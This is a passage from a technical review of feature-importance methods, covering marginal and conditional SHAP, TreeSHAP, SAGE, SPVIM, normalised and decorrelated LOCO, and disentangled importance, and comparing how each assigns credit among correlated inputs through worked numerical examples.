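The proxy, X2, scores 0.24 in both the second and third rows, but the function uses X2 only in the third. In the second row, X2 gets credit only because it tracks X1. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the score alone. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that explain single predictions, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the payoff is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods and ask researchers to report it.

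Chen and colleagues show the same effect in data on 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The marginal version gave body mass index a value of zero for everyone. The conditional version gave it some importance and reduced that of the other inputs.

Marginal SHAP has the same extrapolation problem as permutation importance. Zhu and Apley object that conditional SHAP can make strong effects look small. For example, if the function is X1 + X2 and the inputs have a correlation of −0.9, each input has a coefficient of 1 and a marginal score of 0.80, but a conditional score of only 0.19. The conditional score is low because a high value of one input usually comes with a low value of the other, so learning either one hardly changes the expected prediction.

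### How software computes SHAP

The formula covers every possible set of inputs, and 20 inputs already have more than a million sets. For a linear model with independent inputs there is a shortcut, because the SHAP value of Xⱼ is simply its coefficient times the distance of xⱼ from its mean. For other models, one can approximate the marginal version by sampling:

1. Draw a random order of the inputs and a random case from the data, called a background case.
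2. Replace the background case's values one at a time, in that order, with those of the case to explain.
3. After each replacement, credit the change in the prediction to that input.
4. Repeat many times and average the credits.

Kernel SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, computes the payoffs for a sample of input sets and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the payoff from which inputs are in the set. With the right weights, the coefficients are the SHAP values. Kernel SHAP needs fewer model evaluations than estimating each SHAP value directly by sampling, for similar accuracy.

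*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which calculates SHAP values exactly for trees. It moves down each tree and tracks what proportion of all sets of inputs would reach each leaf, so it doesn't have to go through the sets one by one. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every extra input. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time for their kidney disease data, which have 333 inputs.

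TreeSHAP has a marginal version and a "path-dependent" one. When the path-dependent version reaches a split on a missing input, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training cases. This roughly approximates the conditional version, but the result depends on the tree's structure as well as its predictions. In the earlier example of eight cases, X1 determines Y and X2 agrees with X1 six times. Suppose one tree splits only on X1 and another splits on X2 and then on X1. Both predict 4 when X1 is 1 and 0 when X1 is 0. For a case in which both inputs are 1, the path-dependent values of X1 and X2 are 2 and 0 in the first tree but 1.5 and 0.5 in the second. The marginal version gives 2 and 0 for both trees.

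According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default setting uses the marginal version if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Two people can therefore use the default setting on the same forest and get different values without realizing that supplying background data changes how the values are calculated.

### The outcome never enters

None of these payoffs contains Y, so SHAP values cannot show whether an input makes the predictions better or worse.

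Suppose the outcome Y is still X1 + noise, but the second input is N, a standard normal variable independent of X1 and Y, and the fitted model is X1 + 0.5 × N. With only twenty cases, a regression gives an irrelevant input a weight of at least 0.5 in absolute value about 5% of the time. Because the inputs are independent, marginal and conditional SHAP agree.

| Measure | X1 | N |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.40 |
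| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error when the term is deleted | 1 | −0.25 |
| Intrinsic importance, in squared-error units | 1 | 0 |

In each case, the SHAP value of N is 0.5 times the value of N, so N's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.40, half that of X1. The model's mean squared error is 1.25. Deleting N's term lowers the error to 1, but shuffling N leaves it at 1.25 because shuffling replaces one set of random numbers with another. An analyst who used SHAP to select inputs would keep N, even though it makes the predictions worse.

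*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) considers what it would mean for an input to be irrelevant under each measure, and its terms help describe the conflict. An input is functionally null if the prediction function does not depend on it, and conditionally null if it is conditionally independent of Y. N is conditionally null but not functionally null, and marginal SHAP depends on the prediction function. The proxy X2 in the best predictor is null in both senses, but it still has a conditional SHAP score of 0.24 because it is associated with X1, which the prediction depends on.

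Averaging absolute values can also distort the ranking even when the model is the best possible predictor. Let Y = A + B + noise with independent inputs. A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, while B is 0 in 98 percent of cases and −10 or 10 in one percent each. The mean absolute SHAP values are 1 for A and 0.2 for B, but removing A raises the mean squared error by 1 and removing B raises it by 2. Lundberg and colleagues found inputs like B in mortality data, where some medical tests mattered little on average but a great deal for a few people. They recommend plotting the SHAP values of all cases instead of only the averages.

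SHAP values do depend on the outcome if the payoff is the model's loss on a case instead of its prediction. Lundberg and colleagues used this version to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not apparent from the overall error, but it visibly changed the share of the loss credited to one of the rooms. In the noise example, the marginal version of this measure gives N an average of zero, as permutation importance does. The loss-based measure still describes the fitted model, and the SHAP plots in most papers do not use it.

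### SHAP for an auditor

The noise example doesn't count against SHAP if the question is about the model. An applicant rejected by the model X1 + 0.5 × N may want to know that a meaningless number lowered their score. SHAP shows this, while permutation importance and intrinsic importance are both zero for N. Zhu and Apley make a similar point about measures for a given function in general. A poor model's importance scores will mislead anyone who reads them as facts about the world, but Zhu and Apley see that as a problem with the model.

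Chen and colleagues tested which version of SHAP serves a loan applicant better. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and set up to ten of them to their means, one after another in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. The test nearly guarantees this result because the log-odds are linear in the inputs. Setting an input to its mean removes exactly its marginal SHAP value, so ranking by these values removes the largest contributions first. The experiment illustrates what marginal SHAP values are good for but adds little independent evidence.

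Their second experiment tested how well SHAP helps a biologist find genes, using real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response equal to the sum of 40 of these genes plus noise. With a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, the conditional version found more of the 40 genes at every point in the ranking. The marginal version improved when they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. For finding candidate genes, changing the model can therefore bring much the same benefit as changing the payoff.

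Conditional SHAP may also be useful in audits. A model that excludes a protected attribute such as race may still track it through other inputs, and Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional SHAP values can help to detect this. The auditor's definition of fairness matters. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, demographic parity requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the attribute, and a model that never uses race can violate that. Marginal SHAP gives race a score of zero in such a model, while conditional SHAP can give it a positive score. But a positive conditional score does not show that the model uses race, and comparing average predictions across groups is a simpler way to find the same association.

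### When a relevant input gets zero

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues argue that SHAP also misleads about the model itself. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a definition of relevance from logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no input can be dropped without losing that guarantee.

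Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two inputs, here called A and B:

| A | B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The case to explain has A = 1 and B = 1. Knowing that A is 1 guarantees the prediction of 1, so A is relevant and B is not. If all four combinations of A and B are equally likely, the average prediction is 0.75. It rises to 1 if only A is known, and to 1.25 if only B is known. A therefore adds 0.25 when it comes first and −0.25 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0 even though it is relevant. B adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.25, which is the entire difference between this prediction and the average.

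The calculation is correct, and it shows that an input can influence a prediction and still have a SHAP value of zero. Here, A's two contributions cancel. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples with continuous inputs and continuous functions, so the problem also occurs beyond small tables.

It is less clear how much follows from the example. A's SHAP value is exactly zero only for some input distributions, and it becomes −0.05 if B is 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. A's global score is not zero either, since the mean absolute SHAP value over all four cases is 0.25 for A and 0.5 for B. More generally, when inputs are independent, an input's SHAP values are zero for every case only if the function ignores that input. This is because the function can be split into uncorrelated parts, one for each set of inputs, and SHAP divides each part equally among the inputs in its set.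 Because the parts are uncorrelated, an input's shares cannot cancel over the whole population.

B is also relevant in the population. If Y equals the prediction in the table plus noise, removing B raises the lowest achievable squared error by 0.5, compared with 0.31 for removing A. B matters a great deal when A is 0, and under the logical definition it is irrelevant only for cases in which A is 1. An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision needs an answer for their own case, and here SHAP would point them to the wrong input.

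*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the objection that Shapley values can be defined in ways other than the one it criticises. Létoffé and colleagues now attribute the problem to the payoff and keep the Shapley formula. In their version, a set of inputs has a payoff of 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the case above, A gets a score of 1 and B gets 0. An input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, as they intended.

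Under the new payoff, neither input in the model X1 + 0.5 × N guarantees the prediction alone, but both together do, so each gets one half. The inputs also get one half each in X1 + 0.001 × N. Allowing small changes in the prediction does not help, because a normal variable has no upper or lower limit and could change the prediction by any amount. The logical score is therefore the same for a negligible input as for one that determines nearly all of the prediction. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) proposes related scores that do not depend on how the inputs are distributed, as long as the inputs are independent. These scores are therefore unsuitable as measures of predictive power, which depends on how much an input varies in the population.

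Létoffé and colleagues compared their scores with SHAP on eleven data sets. They measured how well the top five inputs from each method agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, with most weight on the first few. The average agreement was 0.84 on the iris flower data, below 0.6 on most of the others and zero on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that the two sets of scores are essentially uncorrelated, which is too strong for the iris data. The disagreement does not show which method is wrong, because their scores are based on what would guarantee a prediction, while SHAP measures how far each input moves the prediction from the average.

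### Confidence intervals for SHAP

Recent papers attach confidence intervals to SHAP-based scores, and it matters what each of them keeps fixed.

*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the fitted model fixed. It selects the inputs with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, then fits a linear regression that uses them to predict the model's output f(X) instead of Y. The table reports each coefficient with a confidence interval and a p-value. The coefficient's sign gives a direction, which the SHAP score lacks. However, an input with a high SHAP score can have a coefficient of zero. This can happen to X1 if the model contains X1² and X1 is standard normal.

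Kim and colleagues state that the intervals describe the model, but readers may easily mistake a small p-value for evidence about the outcome. In the noise example, the model is exactly linear in X1 and N, so the regression fits without error. N is pure noise, yet it gets a standardised coefficient of 0.45 with a standard error of zero, and therefore the smallest possible p-value.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, replace the fitted model with the true conditional mean μ. They use the marginal version of SHAP and estimate the mean absolute or mean squared SHAP value. Both are then properties of the population, so their correct values do not depend on the learner. This solves the problem in the noise example, where N now scores zero because μ does not depend on it.

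The mean squared SHAP value still does not measure lost predictive power. In the running example, it is 1 for X1 at any correlation, while the intrinsic importance of X1 is 0.64 and falls as the correlation rises. The two measures are equal if the inputs are independent and their effects are additive. Interactions make them differ even when the inputs are independent. In the two-coin example, each coin has a mean squared SHAP value of 0.0625 and an intrinsic importance of 0.25 in squared-error units.

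This target is also harder to estimate than predictive power. Suppose a learner shrinks the best predictor X1 to 0.9 × X1. The mean squared error rises only from 1 to 1.01, because predictive power is flat near its maximum, but the mean squared SHAP value falls from 1 to 0.81. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add correction terms, one of which uses the differences between the outcomes and the fitted predictions. Because the absolute value has a corner at zero, they also replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

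The theory assumes that the input combinations the marginal version creates are reasonably common in real data. Specifically, it limits the ratio between a combination's frequency in the marginal version and its frequency in real data. For two normal inputs, this condition holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the running example, with a correlation of 0.6, doesn't meet it. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Still, correlations of this size are common, and the intervals then have no proven guarantee.

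Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, uses the conditional version. The payoff of a set of inputs is minus the average squared distance between f(X) and the best guess of f(X) from those inputs, so it again does not involve Y. The analyst supplies f, and the main uncertainty is how the inputs depend on each other. In simulations with five independent inputs and 500 cases, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 91 to 96 percent of 100 trials.

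Gnasso also allows f to be an estimate that converges to its limit faster than n^(-1/4), but this condition is too weak for inference about the limit. For example, a fitted function equal to X1 times (1 − n^(-0.3)) meets the condition, but its importance for X1 is too low by a fraction of about 2 × n^(-0.3), which shrinks more slowly than the sampling error. The intervals are therefore reliable only for a fixed function, such as one trained on separate data.

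The table compares the targets. The function is the best predictor in the running example and X1 + 0.5 × N in the noise example, except where the method uses the true conditional mean.

| Source | What it explains | Target | X1 and X2, running example | N, noise example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The fitted model | Standardised linear coefficient | 1 and 0 | 0.45 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | The true conditional mean | Mean squared marginal SHAP | 1 and 0 | 0 |
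| Gnasso | A given function | Conditional Shapley share of its variance | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Williamson and colleagues | The population | Intrinsic importance | 0.64 and 0 | 0 |

Gnasso's values for the running example are the same as those of totally randomised trees. When f is the true conditional mean, the squared-error identity makes each gain in the payoff equal to the gain in the best achievable predictive power, so the target is the population Shapley importance. For any other f, the values divide up the variance of the predictions, whether or not that variance is related to Y.

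## Sharing credit among correlated inputs

The main complaint against intrinsic importance is that it gives low scores to inputs that are near-copies of each other, even when they matter together. Suppose two devices measure almost the same thing. Their readings, X1 and X2, are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, and Y = X1 + X2 + noise. Without X1, the best predictor can reconstruct it almost perfectly from X2, so removing X1 raises the mean squared error by only 0.02. The same is true of X2, but removing both raises the error by 3.98. Someone who sees only the two separate scores may conclude that neither device matters.

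One way to share the credit is to use the Shapley value to divide the 3.98 between the devices. SHAP uses the same rule to divide a prediction, but here it divides predictive power.

### Population Shapley importance

Let v(S) be the predictive power of the best predictor that uses only the inputs in S, minus that of the best constant prediction. The population Shapley importance of Xⱼ is its Shapley value for v, which is the average of the gain v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) over all orders of adding the inputs, where S is the set of inputs added before Xⱼ. This definition does not depend on a fitted model. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that each gain is the intrinsic importance Xⱼ would have if the inputs in S were the only others, so population Shapley importance is a weighted average of intrinsic importances.

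Each of the two devices gets half of the total, 1.99. In the running example, the payoff in squared-error units is 1 for X1 alone, 0.36 for X2 alone and 1 for both. X1 therefore gets 0.82 and the proxy X2 gets 0.18, the same as with totally randomised trees. On the R-squared scale these are 0.41 and 0.09, which sum to the total of 0.5.

A clinic that already records X1 gains nothing from X2, and a clinic without X1 gains 0.36. The 0.18 is the average of these two gains and does not describe any single clinic. It would be the expected gain for someone deciding whether to record X2 with an even chance of already having X1.

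### SAGE

Covert and colleagues proposed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which estimates these values from one fitted model f. For every set S, SAGE averages the model's predictions over the missing inputs and measures how much better this average predicts Y than a constant does. The conditional version averages in the same way as conditional SHAP:

v(S) = E[(Y − E[f(X)])²] − E[(Y − E[f(X) | Xₛ])²]

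If f is the best predictor, E[f(X) | Xₛ] is the best predictor given the inputs in S. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen note that conditional SAGE therefore converges to population Shapley importance under squared error if the fitted model converges to the best predictor.

Unlike the usual SHAP scores, SAGE scores depend on the outcome. In the model X1 + 0.5 × N from the SHAP section, where N is pure noise, N's SAGE score is −0.25 because adding N's term raises the error by 0.25, whether it is added before or after X1.

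For the analyst's formula, 0.7 × X1 + 0.3 × X2, conditional SAGE gives 0.78 to X1 and 0.14 to X2. X2 gets less than its population value of 0.18, even though the formula uses X2 and the best predictor does not. When only X1 is known, the formula's average prediction is 0.88 × X1, which is more accurate than the full formula. Adding X2 after X1 therefore raises the error by 0.058, which offsets part of the credit X2 gets when it is added first.

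### SPVIM

The alternative is to fit a separate model for each set of inputs. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) introduces the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM). It works with any measure of predictive power discussed earlier, including accuracy and AUC.

With p inputs there are 2ᵖ sets, so fitting a model for every set soon becomes impossible. Williamson and Feng use the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted regression. The regression predicts v(S) by adding up one number for each input in S, with the weight

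1 / C(p − 2, k − 1)

for a set of k inputs, where C counts combinations. The numbers must add up to the payoff of all the inputs. In the running example, the two sets with one input each have a weight of 1, so the task is to minimise

(ψ₁ − 1)² + (ψ₂ − 0.36)² subject to ψ₁ + ψ₂ = 1

The separate payoffs add up to 0.36 too much. Taking half of the excess from each gives 0.82 and 0.18, as before. Because the problem is a regression, an analyst can solve it with a sample of sets:

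1. Draw m sets at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
2. For each distinct set, fit a learner that uses only those inputs. Do the same for no inputs and for all of them.
3. Estimate the predictive power of each fitted function on held-out cases or by cross-fitting.
4. Solve the regression on the sampled sets, requiring that the scores add up to the estimated total.

The estimate has two sources of uncertainty, because both the cases and the sets are samples. If m = γn, where n is the number of cases, its variance in large samples is

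(A + B/γ) / n

Here A comes from sampling the cases and B from sampling the sets. Drawing more sets reduces B but not A, so there is little point in making the number of sets, m, much larger than the number of cases, n. The result requires the learner to approach the best predictor faster than n^(-1/4) for every set of inputs, while intrinsic importance requires this for only two functions.

If an input adds nothing to any set of other inputs, its A is zero, and the usual standard error fails, as it does for intrinsic importance. Williamson and Feng again use sample splitting to get a valid test.

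They also expect few distinct sets, since the weights favour very small and very large ones. In an analysis of 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 inputs, they fitted models for only 119 distinct sets. The stated weights should have produced far more, because they give about 62 percent of the probability to sets with between 3 and 34 inputs, and there are so many of these that nearly every draw would be new. Their algorithm requires at least one draw per record, which would yield more than 2,000 distinct sets.

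A count near 119 would arise if the weights had determined the size of each set instead of the set itself. Almost every draw would then contain no inputs, one input, all but one, or all of them. An input's score would be close to the average of its predictive power alone and its intrinsic importance, plus an adjustment that makes the scores add up. With two or three inputs, this adjusted average is the Shapley value, but with 37 it can differ.

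Refitting also goes wrong when the learner suits some inputs better than others. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, study models that combine thousands of gene measurements, which enter linearly, with a few clinical variables, which may enter as curves. Suppose the outcome depends on the square of a clinical variable D, and D correlates with a gene G. A linear refit on G alone shows no effect. Averaging the full model's D² over patients with the same value of G gives the correct curve in G. Van de Wiel and colleagues therefore prefer to keep one model and average over the missing inputs, although the analyst must then model how the inputs depend on each other.

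### An interaction with a proxy

An input can receive Shapley credit even if it neither predicts Y alone nor improves predictions made from the other inputs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which Z and W are independent and standard normal, and Y = Z × W + noise. A third input, Q, is a standard normal proxy for Z that has correlation ρ with Z and is independent of W.

No input predicts Y by itself, because the sign of Z × W is unpredictable from Z, W or Q alone. Z and W together explain a variance of 1, and W and Q together explain ρ², because the best prediction from them is ρ × Q × W. Q therefore helps only when it is added to W alone, which happens in one of the six orders (W, then Q, then Z), so Q gets ρ²/6. The table gives all the scores, with values for ρ = 0.6 in brackets.

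| Input | Alone | Intrinsic importance | Population Shapley importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0 | 1 − ρ² (0.64) | 1/2 − ρ²/3 (0.38) |
| W | 0 | 1 (1) | 1/2 + ρ²/6 (0.56) |
| Q | 0 | 0 (0) | ρ²/6 (0.06) |

The proxy Q also raises the score of W, because W is now useful in combination with Q as well as with Z. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen say that crediting the proxy "is not an error", because Shapley importance is meant to distribute shared information. But anyone who keeps inputs because their scores are positive would keep Q without any benefit.

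### Four cases

Williamson and Feng argue that population Shapley importance "clearly" addresses the problem of correlated inputs. If two inputs are copies and each is predictive alone, intrinsic importance gives both zero, while Shapley importance gives both the same positive value. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept the arithmetic but doubt that it solves the problem. They consider the outcome

Y = β × X1 + γ × (X2 + … + X_d) + noise

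where every input has variance 1, and ask how important X1 is in four cases:

| Case | Coefficients | Inputs | Intrinsic importance of X1 | Population Shapley importance of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ = 0 | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | γ = 0 | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | β = 0 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β = 0 | Identical | 0 | (d − 1)²γ²/d |

The last entry corrects the preprint, which gives γ²d². In case 4, the d − 1 identical terms add up to (d − 1) × γ × X1, so the explained variance is (d − 1)²γ². The scores sum to this total by efficiency, and the d inputs share it equally by symmetry. With ten inputs and γ = 1, the total is 81 and each input gets 8.1. The preprint's formula would give X1 a score of 100, more than all the inputs explain together.

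Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that both measures can mislead. In case 2, X1 looks unimportant although it has a large coefficient, and in case 4, its Shapley score can be large although its coefficient is zero. The corrected value supports the point about case 4 equally well.

However, cases 2 and 4 can describe the same population. With ten identical inputs, case 2 with β = 9 and case 4 with γ = 1 both give Y = 9 × X1 + noise. Any measure that depends only on the population must give X1 the same score in both cases, so it cannot rate X1 as important in only one. The objection is meaningful for near-copies because their coefficients have definite values, but even then nearly identical populations can have very different coefficients.

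### Do the Shapley axioms suit prediction?

Verdinelli and Wasserman also criticise the axioms, which Shapley devised for players who share earnings. The axioms refer to every possible set of inputs, but most sets predict badly, so it is unclear why an input's contribution to them should count. This objection is convincing if all the inputs will be available for every prediction. It is weaker if hospitals record different inputs, though even then the Shapley weights are unlikely to match how often each combination occurs.

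The efficiency axiom makes the scores add up to the total predictive power. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect this when inputs interact. In the earlier example, two coins together determine Y, so the R-squared is 1 and each coin gets half. The split is fair, but a reader could think that dropping one coin leaves half of the predictive power, when it leaves none.

They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether an input with ten times another's score is ten times as important. A Shapley value is the average gain from adding an input, taken over random orders, but people seldom acquire inputs in random order. Intrinsic importance is instead the increase in error from dropping one input.

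Correlation still affects the scores. Let Y = 2 × A + B + noise, where A and B are independent with variance 1, and suppose the data contain ten copies of A. Together the copies explain a variance of 4, so each scores 0.4, while B scores 1. B therefore ranks first, although A explains four times as much variance. If someone deletes nine of the copies, A's score rises to 4 and A ranks first, even though the data still contain the same information.

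Williamson and Feng's intensive-care analysis illustrates a possible benefit of sharing credit. They summarised each measurement by its minimum, average and maximum over 48 hours, so many inputs were closely related. Mean absolute SHAP values often differed widely between summaries of the same measurement, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates consciousness, while SPVIM scores were more similar. SPVIM scores also agreed better between boosted trees and neural networks, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71 compared with 0.37 for SHAP. Agreement between learners is encouraging, but it does not show that either ranking is correct.

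### Rival requirements

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own:

- A measure is zero exactly when the conditional mean μ does not depend on Xⱼ.
- It may depend on the distribution of Xⱼ and on that of the other inputs, but not on the relation between them.
- If μ is linear, it equals the squared coefficient βⱼ².

They admit the third is debatable. The second, freedom from correlation, conflicts with intrinsic importance, which falls as X1 becomes easier to predict from the other inputs.

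The minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues requires only that an input score zero exactly when it adds nothing to the others. Under their usual assumption of independent noise, they treat it as equivalent to Verdinelli and Wasserman's first axiom. Both groups reject population Shapley importance because it gives X2 in the running example a score of 0.18 instead of 0. They disagree about how large a useful input's score should be.

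Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that the analyst's goal must determine how correlated inputs share credit. In their house-price example, discounting the overlap between rooms and floor area suits an analyst who wants each input's unique contribution. It may not suit one who only wants to know which inputs are useful for prediction, since both can be useful.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* starts from the requirement that an input carrying predictive information must score above zero, even if it adds nothing to the other inputs. This contradicts the minimal axiom, under which X2 in the running example must score zero, so no measure can satisfy both. The paper recommends intrinsic importance for selecting inputs and offers its own scores for describing how correlated measurements carry a shared signal.

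### Conditional and marginal SAGE

Conditional SAGE fails the minimal axiom because, like conditional SHAP, it credits an input for the information it carries about the others. Marginal SAGE, like marginal SHAP, ignores how the inputs depend on each other. When the best predictor is X1, marginal SAGE gives X1 a score of 1 and X2 a score of 0.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues state that marginal SAGE satisfies the minimal axiom in full when the noise is independent of the inputs. It does give zero to an input that the best predictor ignores, but it can also give zero to a useful one. Let Y = X1 − 0.6 × X2 + noise, with a correlation of 0.6 between the inputs and a noise variance of 1. Removing X2 raises the lowest achievable error by 0.23, so X2 is useful. The mean squared errors of the averaged predictions are as follows:

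| Known inputs | Averaged prediction, marginal version | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.64 |
| X1 | X1 | 1.36 |
| X2 | −0.6 × X2 | 2 |
| Both | X1 − 0.6 × X2 | 1 |

Adding X2 first raises the error by 0.36, because −0.6 × X2 is a poor prediction when only X2 is known. That prediction does not account for X2's correlation with X1. Adding X2 second lowers the error by 0.36, so its marginal SAGE score is 0. With a coefficient of −0.3 instead of −0.6, the score would be −0.09, even when the model is the best predictor. Conditional SAGE uses the best prediction for each set of known inputs and gives X2 a score of 0.12 in the example from the table.

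The marginal and conditional versions estimate different quantities, and Reyero Lobo and colleagues rightly say that comparing their scores directly is not meaningful. Analysts sometimes substitute the marginal version for the conditional one because it avoids modelling how the inputs depend on each other.

### Removing the effect of correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman offer two ways to remove the effect of correlation instead of sharing credit. The first, normalised LOCO, divides intrinsic importance by the part of the variation in Xⱼ that the other inputs cannot predict:

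ψⱼ / E[(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ])²]

Here ψⱼ is in squared-error units. If μ is linear, the result is βⱼ², so X1 in the running example scores 0.64/0.64 = 1 and X2 scores 0.

The second, decorrelated LOCO, starts from the intrinsic importance Xⱼ would have if it had the same distribution but were independent of the other inputs, with μ unchanged. This is the "free variation" term in the earlier formula for permutation importance. Decorrelated LOCO divides it by the variance of Xⱼ.

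The table compares the measures for X1, where both inputs are standard normal and Y depends only on X1.

| Outcome | Correlation | Intrinsic importance | Population Shapley | Normalised LOCO | Decorrelated LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + noise | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 + noise | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| X1² + noise | 0.6 | 1.74 | 1.87 | 2.72 | 2 |
| X1² + noise | 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.34 | 3.62 | 2 |

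Normalised LOCO removes the effect of correlation when μ is linear, but it overcorrects when μ contains X1², so the score rises with the correlation. The score also depends on the input's units. Converting a height from metres to centimetres divides its normalised score by 10,000 but leaves its intrinsic importance unchanged. Analysts should therefore standardise the inputs before comparing these scores.

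Only decorrelated LOCO is unaffected by correlation in both examples, but it is harder to estimate. Like permutation importance, it requires predictions for combinations of inputs that may never occur. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, Y is 5 × W + noise and another input is approximately 3 × W². Values of W near zero never occur together with large values of the other input, and the estimate was far too small. As with the mean squared SHAP value, errors in the fitted function also harm the estimate more than they harm an estimate of predictive power. A correction exists in theory, but it requires estimating the density of the inputs and works worst when the correlation is strong.

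Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore recommend normalised LOCO for general use. However, in a linear simulation with 21 correlated inputs, the random-forest estimate of an input's normalised LOCO was too low, and the error grew with the correlation. They reduced the error by fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to the residuals.

Neither normalised nor decorrelated LOCO fully answers the complaint about near-copies. When the outcome is X1 + X2 + noise and the two devices have a correlation of 0.99, both measures give each device a score of 1. If the outcome is 2 × X1 + noise instead, the best predictions differ by only 0.02 in mean square, but both measures now give scores of 4 and 0. Population Shapley importance changes only from 1.99 and 1.99 to 2.04 and 1.96. It is much more stable here because it shares credit between the near-copies instead of identifying which one has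 the coefficient. For exact copies, normalised LOCO is 0 divided by 0, and Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that the data cannot determine decorrelated LOCO.

They also sketch, as a proof of concept, a modified Shapley value that gives more weight to sets of inputs that predict well and have little correlation with Xⱼ. In two simulations, this value came closer to decorrelated LOCO than intrinsic importance did.

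### Disentangled feature importance

*Disentangled Feature Importance* shares credit without considering every set of inputs. The method has three steps:

1. Transform the inputs into new variables that are independent of each other.
2. Compute the intrinsic importance of each new variable.
3. Pass this importance back to the original inputs, in proportion to the square of how strongly each input responds to each new variable.

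For the running example, the paper's formula for normal inputs gives

X1 = 0.949 × Z1 + 0.316 × Z2 and X2 = 0.316 × Z1 + 0.949 × Z2

where Z1 and Z2 are independent and standard normal. Since the best predictor is X1, the squared coefficients in the first equation are the importances of Z1 and Z2, 0.9 and 0.1. Passing them back with the same squared weights gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for X1 and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for X2. These are the population Shapley values, and for linear functions of two standard normal inputs the two measures always agree.

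In general, the transformation comes from optimal transport, which matches the distribution of the inputs to independent variables while moving each case as little as possible. A smoothing term makes the match unique. The method is much faster than estimating Shapley values because it doesn't need a separate model for each set of inputs or draws of one input given the others.

A drawback is that the score depends on the transformation. Suppose Y = X1 + noise and X2 is an exact copy of X1. One of the paper's examples takes the shared variable as Z1 and adds an unrelated Z2. Both inputs then score 1, so the scores add up to twice the explained variance. Under the formula for normal inputs, each score approaches 0.5 as the correlation approaches 1. According to the paper, the distance measure, the distribution of the new variables and the amount of smoothing are part of the definition, and analysts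 should report them. Scores from two studies can therefore be compared meaningfully only if these choices are the same.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the method satisfies the minimal axiom only for the new variables and can give high scores to irrelevant inputs. They are right, but this is a fault only if the analyst uses the scores to select inputs. The paper itself warns that a large score does not mean an input is indispensable.

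### Measuring groups

An analyst who knows which inputs belong together can avoid much of this dispute by measuring them as a group. The two devices have an intrinsic importance of 0.02 each but 3.98 as a group, and the group value still measures how much predictive power is lost without them.

If the groups are unclear, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one input, adding the input that correlates most strongly with the group, and repeating until the group contains every input. A plot of the group's intrinsic importance against its size shows where the score jumps. For the devices, it would jump from 0.02 to 3.98 when the second input is added. Intrinsic importance cannot fall as the group grows, but normalised LOCO can, which makes its plot harder to read.

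A Shapley calculation can also treat groups of inputs as players. In the example with ten copies of A, the group of copies scores 4 and B scores 1, however many copies there are. Grouping also reduces the number of sets, since a thousand genes can count as one player. But a group's Shapley score need not equal the sum of its members' scores. In the example Y = Z × W + noise with ρ = 0.6, Z and its proxy Q score 0.38 and 0.06 separately but 0.5 as a group, and W falls from 0.56 to 0.5. The choice of groups therefore helps define what the scores measure, and it should not depend on the results.

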